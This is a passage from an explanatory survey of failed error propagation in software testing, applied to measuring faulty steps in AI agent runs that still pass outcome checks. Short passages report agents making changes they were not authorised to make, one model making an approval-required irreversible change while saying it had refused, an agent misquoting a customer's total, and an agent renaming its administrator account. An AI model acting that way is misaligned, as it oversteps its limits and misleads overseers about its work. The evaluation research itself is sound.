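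The type of mutation also mattered. Changing a condition such as "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" made the state wrong in only 29% of runs, because the two conditions differ only when the compared values are equal. Reversing a condition made the state wrong in 80% of runs. Deleting a call to a method that returns nothing often caused an error that lasted to the end of the test, but only about a quarter of those errors made the test fail. Du and colleagues suggest such differences could help explain why published rates of coincidental correctness and failed error propagation in Java range from 0% to 56.4%.

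### Multiplying along a chain

Engineers who build systems from many modules need to know which modules let errors through. In *EPIC* (2004), Hiller, Jhumka and Suri define *error permeability* as the probability that a module's output is wrong, given that a particular input to it is wrong. They estimate this probability by injecting errors and counting how often the output changes, much as Voas estimated propagation.

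Multiplying the permeabilities of consecutive modules gives the probability that an error passes through all of them. If three modules have permeabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, an error entering the first one reaches the final output with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. A perfect check on the final output would therefore miss 64% of these errors, while a perfect check after the first module would miss only 10%.

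Hiller and his co-authors applied the method to software that controls the brakes for stopping aircraft on short runways. They flipped single bits in each module's inputs, with up to 4,000 injections per input. Of the 22 possible routes to the system's output, only three had a probability above zero of carrying an error. One module, which reads the brake pressure, let no injected errors through. But it gives no protection against an error that starts in its own output, which would pass through the next module about 90% of the time.

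The number of checks the system needed depended on where the errors were introduced. When the researchers injected errors only at the system's inputs, four checks caught as many as seven did. When they injected errors throughout the system's memory, four checks caught just over half as many errors in the modules' working data as seven did.

Multiplication is valid only if each number is the probability that an error passes through a module after passing through all the earlier ones. Measuring each module separately may not give that probability. Suppose two modules in a row both take the remainder after dividing by 4. Tested separately on random errors in numbers from 1 to 100, each lets through about 76% of errors, and multiplying gives 57%. But the first module always outputs a number from 0 to 3, which the second leaves unchanged. Every error that passes through the first module therefore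 passes through the second, so about 76% of errors pass through both.

Multiplying can also give too high a figure. If the first module multiplies by 4 instead, it passes on every error, but the second module then always returns 0, so the true figure is zero while the estimate is still 76%.

Hiller and colleagues describe several other ways the estimates can fail. A module may respond differently when two of its inputs are wrong at once. A wrong output may change the system's surroundings and therefore its later inputs, as when a wrong brake pressure changes the aircraft's speed. Permeability also depends on the workload and the kind of error, so values obtained by flipping bits may not apply to a programmer's mistake. A module can also produce an output that looks correct while keeping a wrong value in its internal state, which could cause trouble later. For these reasons, they mostly use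 the combined figures to rank parts of a system, not as exact probabilities.

### What one pass or fail can hold

Scoring a run as pass or fail is also a many-to-one operation, because it reduces everything that happened to one of two values. *Information Transformation* (Clark, Feldt and colleagues, 2015) points out that the output of a deterministic program can carry at most log₂ n bits about its input, where n is the number of possible outputs. With two possible outputs, the limit is 1 bit. This limit applies to the score even if the agent behaves randomly, and whether the score comes from a fixed database comparison or from a model acting as judge.

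A pass/fail score gives one full bit of information only if passing and failing are equally likely. When 90% of runs pass, each result gives an average of 0.47 bits, and when 99% pass, it gives 0.08. A run of ten steps, each either right or wrong, has 1,024 possible patterns, and a score with only two values cannot distinguish them all.

The one-bit limit doesn't show how many passing runs contain faulty steps. As with the remainder function, that number depends on which faults occur and whether they change the result of the particular check. One bit is enough for a shop that only wants to know whether $60 reached the right card. A pass/fail check on a step has the same limit, but it can test something different, such as whether the agent looked up the delivery date.

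## Checking each unit or only the whole system

Testers can check what each unit of a program returns to the code that called it, a middle option between checking every line and checking only the final output. A unit is a smaller part of the program, such as a method in Java (a function that belongs to a class). Jahangirova and colleagues measured how many errors each option would miss for bugs that programmers really made.

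### Where the difference disappears

Jahangirova and her co-authors divide failed error propagation into three kinds, based on the point by which the error has disappeared or can no longer be seen.

- In *internal* failed error propagation, the difference disappears before the method returns. The remainder function does this on the input 5.
- In *external* failed error propagation, nothing outside the method differs after it returns. The version of that function that returns only whether x is at least 0 does this on the input 4.
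- In *system-level* failed error propagation, the final output of the whole program is the same. The shop software that put a kettle's delivery 21 days ago instead of 12 would do this if one of its methods had calculated the number. Anyone checking that method would see the mistake, but the refund decision is the same.

Internal failed error propagation implies external, and external implies system-level. Once the faulty program's state matches the correct one, both versions continue from the same place through the same code, so nothing later can differ unless the program runs the faulty line again. The shop example shows that the reverse doesn't hold. Moving a check later can therefore make a given error harder to catch, but never easier, provided that each check compares everything visible from its position.

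### Real bugs, one method at a time

The researchers took the correct versions from Defects4J, which stores the developers' fix for each of its 395 bugs. Of these fixes, 386 change code inside a method. The researchers excluded methods with only one statement, because no later statement could erase an error. That left 459 methods to study.

Each fault also had to run many times, because an error may disappear on some inputs but not others. The researchers adapted EvoSuite, which generates Java tests automatically, to aim for 1,000 different runs through each fault.

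To decide which states to compare, they then had to match points in the two versions, because if a fix adds two lines, line 12 of the faulty version may correspond to line 14 of the fixed one. They found the matching points with a program that treats each version as a tree of statements and finds the shortest list of insertions, deletions and changes that turns one tree into the other. For each run, they first compared everything visible outside the method. If that was identical, they compared the variables just before the return, then the routes through the code, and finally the variables at each earlier pair of matching points.

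EvoSuite produced large enough test suites for 329 of the methods, which ran 258,372 times in total. In 139,010 runs (53.8%), the fault changed something outside the method. In the other 119,362, the researchers found no difference at any point they compared. No run had a wrong state inside the method and a correct result outside it.

Jahangirova and colleagues read the fixes to find out why. In 35% of the methods, the fix changed a return statement or added a condition that returns a value or throws an exception. One date-conversion method, for instance, lacked a separate branch for dates before 1970. When that branch was needed, the method returned a wrong date immediately, so no later step could correct it. In another 13% of the bugs, they judged that any wrong value would reach the output. They also suspect that Java's style contributes, because it encourages programmers to split work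 into small methods that do little to the data after a fault.

Their example of an error that always reaches the output is a method that adds up squared measurement errors, but multiplies each one by a weight when it should divide. However, if two measurement errors are equal and have weights of 2 and 0.5, the final total is still correct, since 2 + 0.5 equals 0.5 + 2, even though the running total is wrong after the first term. The experiment would not have recorded this, because the researchers placed no comparison points inside loops, where they considered checks too difficult to define. Such exact coincidences must be rare, but errors may disappear more easily in other loops.

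The zero also covers only the methods that EvoSuite could handle. EvoSuite produced no suitable tests for 130 of the 459 methods, and at least one of those 130 did show internal failed error propagation when the researchers later ran the whole program. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most about 14 in a million runs. This calculation treats every run as independent, although hundreds of runs exercise the same fault. If we count methods instead of runs, a random sample of 329 methods would still have a 5% chance of missing a problem that affects 0.9% of methods.

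### Mutants and whole-program runs

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,125 mutants of correct methods, and this time errors did disappear. Where possible, they chose one method at random from each of five size groups in each project. They kept only mutants that some test could detect, so that a harmless change would not count as a hidden fault.

The system-level experiment used Closure Compiler, the only one of the six projects that is a complete program rather than a library. It reads a JavaScript file and writes a shorter version that should do the same thing. The experiment ran the faulty and fixed versions of the compiler on thousands of files from popular projects and compared the outputs.

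| Experiment | Runs | Internal | External | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults, single methods | 258,372 | 0 | 0 | Not measured |
| Mutants, single methods | 889,375 | 14,376 (1.6%) | 33,362 (3.75%) | Not measured |
| Real faults, whole compiler | 528 | 8 (1.5%) | 8 (1.5%) | 60 (11.4%) |

Jahangirova and colleagues conclude that mutants corrupt a program's state differently from real faults. They may be right, but the two samples differed in other ways. The mutant sample drew equally from each size group of methods, which may have given long methods more weight than they had among the real bugs. Errors have more chances to disappear in long methods. The mutant cases also came from only three of the six projects, and Commons Math supplied 78% of the external ones.

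### Four bugs in one compiler

The 11.4% at system level has a much narrower basis than the zero for single methods. The JavaScript files triggered only 22 of the compiler's 132 bugs, and only four of these showed the effect. One bug accounted for 41 of the 60 cases, in 200 runs. Two others accounted for eight each, in 20 and 15 runs, and the fourth for three, in 23 runs.

Without the bug that supplied 41 cases, the rate falls to 19 in 328 runs, or 5.8%. Weighting all bugs equally also gives 5.8%. Jahangirova and colleagues' 95% interval of 8.8% to 14.4% again treats the runs as independent. Counted by bug instead of by run, 4 of 22 bugs (18%) had at least one case, with an interval from about 5% to 40%. The count of four may be too low, since seven of the 18 bugs with no cases had four or fewer runs.

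The same 528 runs allow a better comparison, because the program, faults and inputs are identical and only the position of the check changes. The fault made the state wrong in 484 of them. The output file differed in 424 of those, so a check on the output would catch 88% of the wrong states. In 52 of the remaining 60, the difference was still visible when the faulty method returned, so a check at that point would catch 476, or 98%. The last eight runs, all from a single bug, would need a check inside the method. The exact percentages would surely change with another program, but the advantage of the earlier check doesn't depend on comparing mutants with real faults or libraries with a compiler.

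Abou Assi and colleagues found a similar pattern in two programs that process HTML and XML. They examined nine faulty versions and 464 tests that passed despite a wrong state. In all 464 tests, the state was still wrong when the faulty function returned, so the error disappeared later. However, their comparison included the function's local variables, which code outside the function can't read, so a check on what the function returned might have missed some of these errors.

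### Why the published rates differ so much

Jahangirova and colleagues report that the rates in earlier work range from 7.4% to 78%. The 78% comes from 12 real faults in one C program of about 1,000 lines. The 7.4% comes from 19 deliberately inserted faults in Java and measures coincidental correctness. Because the lowest figure uses the broader definition, differences in definition can't fully explain the range.

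The average share of tests that pass despite a wrong state depends heavily on which faults the researchers include, because the share varies widely between faults. In the earlier study by Abou Assi's group, 41 of the 148 faulty versions had no such tests. In 20 versions, they made up more than 60% of the tests, including one version where they made up 99.3%. Four of the eight earlier studies that Jahangirova and colleagues list also took programs from the same collection, the Siemens suite, which consists of small programs with inserted faults.

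Inserted faults do not always produce higher rates than real ones. In C programs, Wang and colleagues (2009) found coincidental correctness in 36% of cases with mutants and 53.75% with real faults. Jahangirova and colleagues found a higher rate with mutants in Java, though they measured a narrower effect than coincidental correctness.

The oracle may explain more of the spread. *Inner Oracles* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2015) paired 139 mutants of four Java programs with the programs' existing tests. In 43.4% of the pairs where the test made the state wrong, the test could not catch the mutant even after the researchers had added as many assertions on the output as they could. They attributed only 294 of these 1,369 pairs to an error that had disappeared. In the other 1,075, the final state was still wrong, but Java's access rules hid the wrong value from the test, for example in a private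 field. Counting only the errors that disappeared would lower the rate to about 10%.

Jahangirova and colleagues compared objects by writing out their full contents, including private fields, so most of those 1,075 pairs would probably have counted as visible in their experiment. Their result of zero therefore applies to a check at the boundary of a method that uses unusually complete information. An ordinary test would detect less.

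The sharpest contrast is with Abou Assi and colleagues, who used the same Defects4J bugs but kept the developers' tests and assertions. Of the tests that had a wrong state, 97% still passed. Most of these tests come from Closure Compiler, but the share is still about 88% without it. Their method can't distinguish an error that disappeared from one that the assertions didn't check, because the test passes in both cases.

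Their tests also covered much more code than a single method. On average, a Closure Compiler test runs 734 different methods, while a test for Commons Lang, a library of small utilities, runs nine. Hidden errors per failing test tended to increase with the number of methods a test ran, although the researchers describe the trend across projects as not very strong. The hidden errors travelled along longer paths than the errors that made tests fail, and those paths had more branches and remainder operations.

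### Where to put a few assertions

An assertion after every line would catch the most errors, but somebody has to write and maintain each one. Jahangirova and colleagues trace the question of where to place a limited number of assertions back to Voas and Miller. In 1994, Voas and Miller proposed placing assertions at only some locations, chosen using sensitivity analysis, which estimates how often errors at each location would reach the output. *Software Testability Measurement for Assertion Placement and Fault Localization* likewise recommends assertions where the planned tests are likely to miss faults.

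The best place for an assertion also depends on how many tests will be run. Suppose a tester can add only one assertion, at either line A or line B. A fault in line A would make the state wrong in 20% of runs and the output wrong in 2%. A fault in line B would make the state wrong in 1% of runs and the output wrong in 0.01%. With 10 random tests, an assertion at A raises the chance of catching its fault from 18% to 89%, while one at B raises it from 0.1% to only 10%. With 300 tests, the output check alone would almost certainly expose a fault at A, so the assertion is more useful at B, where it raises the chance from 3% to 95%.

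These calculations need realistic estimates of how errors propagate. Sensitivity analysis partly relies on mutants (artificially introduced faults), but Jahangirova and colleagues warn against using them to decide where checks should go. In the Java methods they studied, results from mutants would have supported putting assertions inside the methods, but in more than a quarter of a million runs with real faults, such assertions would have caught nothing extra. They advise developers to strengthen checks of what each method returns and changes instead. For tests of a complete system, they advise checking intermediate results as well as the final output.

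Internal assertions can still be worth having when they are easy to write. Xiong and colleagues describe a method that checks whether a list contains more positive or negative numbers, but wrongly counts zeros as negative. Given the list −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, it correctly reports more positives, even though it counts three negatives instead of two. An assertion that works for every list would have to count the negatives again, but for this one list the tester can assert that the count is 2. Xiong and colleagues call this kind of check on the internal state for one particular input an inner oracle. They acknowledge that it may break more easily than an output check when programmers rewrite the code.

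A check at a unit's boundary has to examine the actual values. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues (2020) inserted 10,287 faults into components of ten C and C++ programs and recorded the data that passed between each component and the program using it. Of the experiments in which the fault had an effect, 55.6% produced wrong data at this boundary. Wrong data came without an error signal nearly three times as often as with one. Most of the wrong values were close to the right ones, so a check that rejects only impossible values would let many of them through.

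How much a unit reveals about its work also limits what tests can detect. Programmers usually hide a module's inner workings from the rest of the program, which makes the module easier to reuse and prevents mistakes at its interface. Voas and Miller argued that a module likely to hide faults should return as much of its internal state as is practical, because that information may expose a fault that tests would otherwise miss. In *How assertions can increase test effectiveness*, Voas (1997) found that hiding information can harm the testing of whole systems, though not always.

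### A prediction for agents

In an agent run, a sub-task such as finding the order or deciding whether the customer qualifies would correspond to a method, and the final database and reply to the program's output. If errors propagate through agent runs as they did through the Java programs, checking the result each sub-task passes to the next should catch nearly as many errors as checking every step. A single check at the end should miss more, especially when many sub-tasks follow the faulty one.

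The first half of this prediction has stronger support in software, at least for Java and for checks that can see everything a method changes. The second half depends mainly on four compiler bugs and on the trend Abou Assi and colleagues found in larger tests. Researchers could test both halves by inserting faults into agent runs and comparing what checks in the three positions detect. The first half would be wrong if step checks caught many errors that sub-task checks missed.

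In the kettle refund, whether a check on the eligibility sub-task catches the skipped carrier look-up depends on what the sub-task must return. If it returns only "yes, the customer qualifies", the answer is correct for a kettle that arrived 12 days ago, so the check passes even though the agent never contacted the carrier. If it must also return the delivery date and the carrier's tracking record, as Voas and Miller's advice would suggest, the missing record shows that the agent skipped the look-up before it pays the refund. The check should compare the record with the carrier's own data, since an agent that skipped the look-up could also make up a date.

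## How a faulty step can leave an agent's outcome looking correct

Skipping the carrier look-up is one of many faults that can leave a refund correct. An outcome check catches a fault only if four conditions hold, which match reaching, infecting, propagating and revealing in a program. The agent must take the faulty step. The step must introduce an error, either in the agent's beliefs or in the world. That error, or one of its effects, must last until the end of the run. And the check must cover the part that is wrong.

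### The four conditions in an agent run

Experimenters who plant faults have to make sure the agent reaches them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) plants faults in an agent's tools, for example by changing a number in a result by 20 to 60 percent. It counts a fault only if the agent calls the affected tool. For two fault types, a missing tool and a changed tool format, the researchers chose tools that a correct solution would use. Even so, these faults took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials.

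The error from a faulty step usually starts in the agent's beliefs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs back to their origin. The fault first affected the agent's goals, plans or evidence in 71 runs, and outside files, databases or services in only two. All of these runs failed, so faults that leave the outcome looking correct may start elsewhere. The error's location affects how the agent can repair it, since rereading a record can correct a wrong belief but can't reverse a payment.

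Checks on agent software can have the same gaps that Vera-Pérez and colleagues found in Java tests. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, tested 12 automated checks on software that rebuilds the visible conversation in an agent's chat window. An outside reader specified ten faulty versions, and five passed every check. Three of them never produced a wrong internal state on any test input. The other two corrupted the software's record of events already received, which none of the checks examined.

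### Four routes to a passing result

Suppose the customer ordered the $60 kettle with a toaster, and the shop sent them in separate parcels. The kettle arrived 12 days ago. The agent calls the tracking tool with the toaster's parcel number and records the result as the kettle's delivery date. The mistaken call is the fault, and the wrong date in the agent's notes is the error. If the toaster arrived 40 days ago, the agent may refuse a refund that the customer is entitled to, and the run will then fail an outcome check. But the run can still pass in four ways.

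In *collapse*, the wrong state leads to the same answer as the right one. If the toaster arrived 5 days ago, both dates are within the 30-day limit, so the agent correctly pays $60. Mohammadi (2026) gives a similar case in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated refund desk where a program repeats a correct scripted run with one step changed. One change skips the eligibility check and refunds the order total. The refund is correct in the 25 of 50 cases where the customer is owed the full price, but too large in the other 25, where the shop charges a restocking fee.

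In *replacement*, a later tool result or another agent supplies the right value, and the run continues without anyone noticing the error. Say the toaster arrived 40 days ago, but a second agent, which handles payments, looks up the kettle's parcel itself, finds the correct date and pays the refund.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into multi-agent question-answering systems. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents may have supplied the right information, or some agents may have recognised the error and rejected it. Final accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

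In *recovery*, the agent notices its error and repairs it. Before deciding on the refund, it sees that the tracking record describes a toaster, and it repeats the look-up with the kettle's number. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in the model's weights and observed two ways agents recovered from malformed tool calls. Some agents saw that the change they wanted had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's required format and found the mismatch. Depending on the model, 3.3% to 25.9% of runs with a malformed call still completed the task. The paper reports these figures as recovery rates, but they may include runs that succeeded by other routes.

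An agent can recover only if it sees something that contradicts the error. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) made an airline tool report that it had changed a booking when it had not. The agent could discover this by reading the booking again. In 57 of the 101 runs where the agent relied on the false report, it never saw the unchanged booking. In another 27, it saw the booking only after relying on the report. By the end of 26 of those 27 runs, the agent no longer claimed that the change had gone through, but He and colleagues warn that this doesn't show it repaired any earlier effects.

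Undoing an agent's actions can be harder than correcting its beliefs. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have restored the account's name. Similarly, if a refund agent pays $95 and then takes back $35, the customer ends up with the correct $60, but the shop's records hold two transactions. This run passes a check on the net amount but may fail an exact comparison with the expected database.

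In *lack of observation*, the error remains at the end of the run, but the check does not examine it. Suppose the toaster arrived 5 days ago and the agent correctly pays $60, but also saves the wrong delivery date in the kettle's record. The shop will later use that date to work out when the guarantee ends. A check that covers only the amount and the card passes the run.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for changes that the user had not authorised in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. An agent asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on a linked internal ticket. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made such a change. That figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, for which the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. The figure was 4.1% without those requests, which don't test in the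 same way whether a goal check misses real damage.

The error can also be in what the agent said. One airline run that Cao and colleagues examined had a perfect score, although the agent told the customer the total was $282 when the tool results implied $542.

A broader outcome check misses fewer errors. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with an expected one in each of 507 business tasks. Agents can take different routes and recover from failed calls, but the comparison fails runs that create duplicate records or change unrelated ones. It would catch the wrong delivery date in the kettle's record, but on its own it would miss the misquoted total, which appeared only in the conversation.

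### Which routes count as failed error propagation

Collapse and replacement both fit testers' definition of failed error propagation. Collapse is like a program taking the right branch despite a wrong value, and replacement is like a program overwriting a bad sensor reading before using it. Recovery also fits the definition, because the error is gone by the time the check runs, but an evaluator may want to give credit for it. An agent that compares a tracking record with the order might also catch the next wrong parcel, whereas an agent that benefits from collapse will avoid a bad outcome next time only if the wrong date again falls within the limit.

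Lack of observation is a failure to reveal an error that did reach the end of the run. Jahangirova and colleagues define failed error propagation more broadly, to include cases where the oracle is placed where it can't access the wrong state. Their definition would cover a check on the agent's reply that can't read the database. Separating failure to reveal from failure to propagate is more useful here, because broadening the final check helps only if the error is still present.

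This division depends on what counts as the end state. A sensible choice is to include everything that affects people or later runs: the shop's records, the messages sent and any memory the agent keeps for future conversations. This excludes the log, which also remains after the run but always contains the faulty step. If the log were included, every masked fault would count as a failure to reveal, even those the agent had repaired.

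With this choice, the refund without a carrier look-up is a case of collapse, provided we treat the missing delivery date as an error in what the agent knows. If the shop requires agents to save the tracking record with each refund, that record is still missing at the end of the run, and a check that ignores it does not detect the error. Whether skipping the look-up is itself harmful is a separate question.

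Whether a faulty run looks correct can also depend on which part of it is checked. Another of Mohammadi's changes refunds the wrong amount but leaves the reply unchanged, so a check on the reply passes the run and a check on the refund fails it. Similarly, in *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), models from one family made a change that needed prior approval while saying they had refused. A judge reading only their account would score this as a safe refusal, but comparing the databases reveals the change.

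### Comparing faulty runs with clean ones

A tester can compare a faulty deterministic program with the correct version on the same input and know that any difference comes from the fault. An agent, however, may act differently each time it attempts the same task. Khurdi gave agents a task that required a board's approval before an irreversible change. Claude Opus 4.6 made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 12 of 32. One run of either agent would be weak evidence of how often it breaks the rule, and one run after a planted fault would be equally weak evidence of whether the fault mattered.

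Researchers who test neural networks have the same problem, because training the same network twice gives different results. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, train the original network and a mutant (a version with a deliberate fault) several times and count how many copies of each handle a given input correctly. In their example, 17 of 20 originals and 11 of 20 mutants are correct. If the fault made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 0.082 by Fisher's exact test. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the input does not "kill" the mutant, meaning it does not count as detecting the fault. With 18 correct originals, the probability would be 0.031 and the input would kill the mutant.

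The same approach works for agents, with repeated runs in place of repeated training. For a given agent, task, outcome check and fault at step t, let

- p_fault be the probability that the check passes when the fault occurs at step t, and
- p_clean be the probability that it passes when the agent takes a correct step there instead.

The *masking rate*, p_fault, is the share of faulty runs that pass. The fault's visible effect is p_clean − p_fault, where p_clean is the share of clean runs that pass. If this difference is zero, an evaluator can't detect the fault from the pass rate, however many runs they collect.

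The faulty runs and their clean counterparts should start from the same state. Otherwise, runs that got as far as step t might do better because nothing had gone wrong before then. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes saving the state just before an action, trying two actions from that point and letting the agent finish both runs. In the refund example, one branch would track the kettle's parcel and the other the toaster's. Repeating both branches many times gives estimates of p_clean and p_fault.

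The masking rate means little without the clean pass rate. In Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a program replaced one detail of the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Gurram compared each of these runs with a run of the same model on the same task without the change, for 1,085 pairs in total. Only 25.5% of the faulty runs passed, which might suggest that the fault ruined three runs in four. But only 47.6% of the clean runs passed, so the fault's effect was 22 percentage points. (The scoring also examined the tool calls, so it was stricter than an outcome check.)

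Individual pairs of runs can also be misleading. In 286 pairs only the clean run passed, and in 47 only the faulty run did. The wrong city probably didn't help in those 47. Two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini, one of the models, gave different results about 15% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so some of the 286 failures must also be due to chance.

Evaluators also need to report how often the fault took effect, because the clean and faulty pass rates are not always enough to judge an agent's robustness. Gemini-2.0-Flash passed 5.1% of its clean runs and 4.6% of its faulty ones, but it executed no tool in 165 of its 175 faulty runs, so there was usually no call to corrupt. Without that count, the masking rate alone would make it look extremely fragile, and the small difference between its pass rates would make it look almost immune to faults.

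### The same pass rate from different routes

The figures in this example are invented. Three agents each handle 100 refunds in which an experimenter makes them track the toaster instead of the kettle. The outcome check covers only the refund amount and the card. Each agent passes 90% of its clean runs and 60% of its faulty ones. The masking rate, which is the share of faulty runs that pass, is therefore 60%, and the fault's visible effect, which is the drop in the pass rate, is 30 points.

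| Result of 100 faulty runs (invented) | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through collapse | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Passes through replacement | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Passes through recovery | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Passes through lack of observation | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| All passes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Failures | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Each run counts under only one category. A run that ends with the wrong date still in the shop's records counts as lack of observation, even though the refund was correct only because that date fell within the limit.

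Agent A mostly benefits from wrong dates that happen to fall within the 30 days. Agent B usually notices that it has tracked the wrong parcel. Agent C pays the right amount but often leaves a wrong date in the kettle's record. If recovery is included, failed error propagation accounts for 55 of the 60 passes for each of A and B, but only 15 for C.

The evaluator could tell the agents apart by changing the task or the check. If every toaster had arrived more than 30 days ago and the agents otherwise behaved as before, the runs that had passed because of collapse or lack of observation would end in a wrongly refused refund. Agent A would pass on 15 of its 100 faulty runs, B on 50 and C on 10. If the evaluator instead kept the original dates but also checked the delivery date in the kettle's record, A and B would each pass on 55 and C on 15. The clean runs would still pass 90% of the time in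 both cases.

The evaluator also needs enough runs to detect the fault. With only 20 clean and 20 faulty runs, each agent would be expected to pass 18 of the clean runs and 12 of the faulty ones. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.065 for that difference, so an evaluator using the 0.05 threshold would miss a fault that lowers the pass rate by 30 percentage points. That result would not prove that the fault was masked. With 100 runs of each kind, the expected 90 and 60 passes would leave almost no doubt that the fault mattered, but the evaluator would still need the changed dates or the broader check to tell A, B and C apart.

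## How often successful agent runs contain faulty steps

Experiments with planted faults show what an error can do, but they don't measure how often agents make their own mistakes in runs that pass. Several groups have looked for such mistakes, and their results range from under 4% of steps to more than three-quarters of runs, mostly because they counted different things.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

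Researchers first measured how often correct answers follow from faulty steps in mathematics, where a model writes out a solution and a grader usually checks only the final answer. For *ProcessBench* (2024), human experts marked the first wrong step, if any, in solutions to four sets of problems. On the easiest set, 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. The share was 18.8% on the next set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest. Harder problems also needed longer solutions, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake.

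*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several ways a wrong solution can still end in the right answer. If a problem requires only m + n, a solution that finds 9 and 20 instead of 7 and 22 still gets 29. A model may also round too early without changing the answer, because only one decimal place is required. Both are cases of collapse, in which the wrong state and the right one lead to the same result. Other cases are harder to explain. One model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line gave the correct answer, x = 73. It may have memorized the answer or worked it out without writing the reasoning down.

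Models have improved greatly since 2024, but they still make such mistakes on hard problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had correct answers, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step.

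Most of those 24 errors did little damage. Eight were in a line of reasoning that the model dropped or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. Only two solutions, about 1% of those with correct answers, lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one of them, the model had to count how many of a system's characteristic values (eigenvalues) were below 14. It wrongly assumed that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

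The figure of 24 is uncertain. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, two language models debated labels for all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without knowing who had proposed each label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error for only 79% of the solutions both had labelled. The lead author had to decide 16 of the 24 labels. Yeadon and colleagues also note that knowing the correct answer may have made subtle errors easier to miss.

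Automatic checks can miss even more. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses one check for arithmetic errors and another for missing intermediate results. Together, they found fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers.

### Wrong steps in successful tool-using runs

An agent can make mistakes in dealing with the outside world as well as in its reasoning. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 runs. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted the same 200 tasks. Equal numbers of tasks came from HotpotQA (questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages), GAIA (mostly web research), BFCL (sequences of tool calls) and τ²-bench.

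A step here is one message from the agent, including any tool calls in it. The annotators labelled each step correct, neutral or wrong. In a wrong step, the agent might misread a tool's result, invent evidence, break a policy or repeat a failed action without changing anything. The neutral label is for reasonable attempts that achieve little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. Without it, annotators might have counted ordinary exploration as a fault.

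Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. Fan and colleagues therefore had a separate group label 100 of the runs without these suggestions, and 84% of the new labels matched the originals.

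| Benchmark | Successful runs | Average steps in a successful run | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 161 | 2.7 | 14.0% | 64.6% |
| GAIA | 83 | 4.0 | 12.4% | 62.6% |
| BFCL | 102 | 11.5 | 3.8% | 31.9% |
| τ²-bench | 126 | 12.6 | 8.0% | 48.0% |

Wrong steps were roughly five to eight times as common in unsuccessful runs as in successful ones. An evaluator can therefore infer a good deal about how the agent worked from the outcome, but can't tell which successful runs contain mistakes.

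These percentages are shares of steps, and the share of runs with at least one wrong step can be very different. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human graders judged more than half of the steps in Claude Sonnet 4's math solutions to be correct, but only 4 of the 72 solutions had no wrong step.

In 126 successful runs on τ²-bench, 8.0% of the steps were wrong, or about 127 steps. If these were spread evenly, nearly every successful run would contain one. If they were concentrated in average-length runs where every step was wrong, only about ten runs, or 8%, would be affected.

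If every step within a benchmark were equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others, then by the formula given earlier for repeated tests, about 65% of successful τ²-bench runs and 33% of successful HotpotQA runs would contain a wrong step. HotpotQA's figure is lower, despite its higher share of wrong steps, because its successful runs are much shorter. The true figures are probably lower than these estimates because wrong steps tend to occur together.

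Faulty steps occur together partly because of how Fan and colleagues label them. After an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Suppose an agent tracks the toaster's parcel instead of the kettle's, uses the date it finds to decide that the customer qualifies, pays the refund and confirms it. Under this rule, that one mistake produces four wrong steps. If the agent notices the mistake immediately and repeats the look-up, only one step is wrong. The measure therefore depends on how long agents rely on their mistakes as well as how often they make them.

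The share of correct steps can also be misleadingly high for a weak agent. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five models but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making more mistakes.

### Corrupt success in customer service

Cao and colleagues counted whole runs instead. They had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempt τ-bench's retail and airline tasks four times each. They then checked each run against four conditions for what they call procedural integrity:

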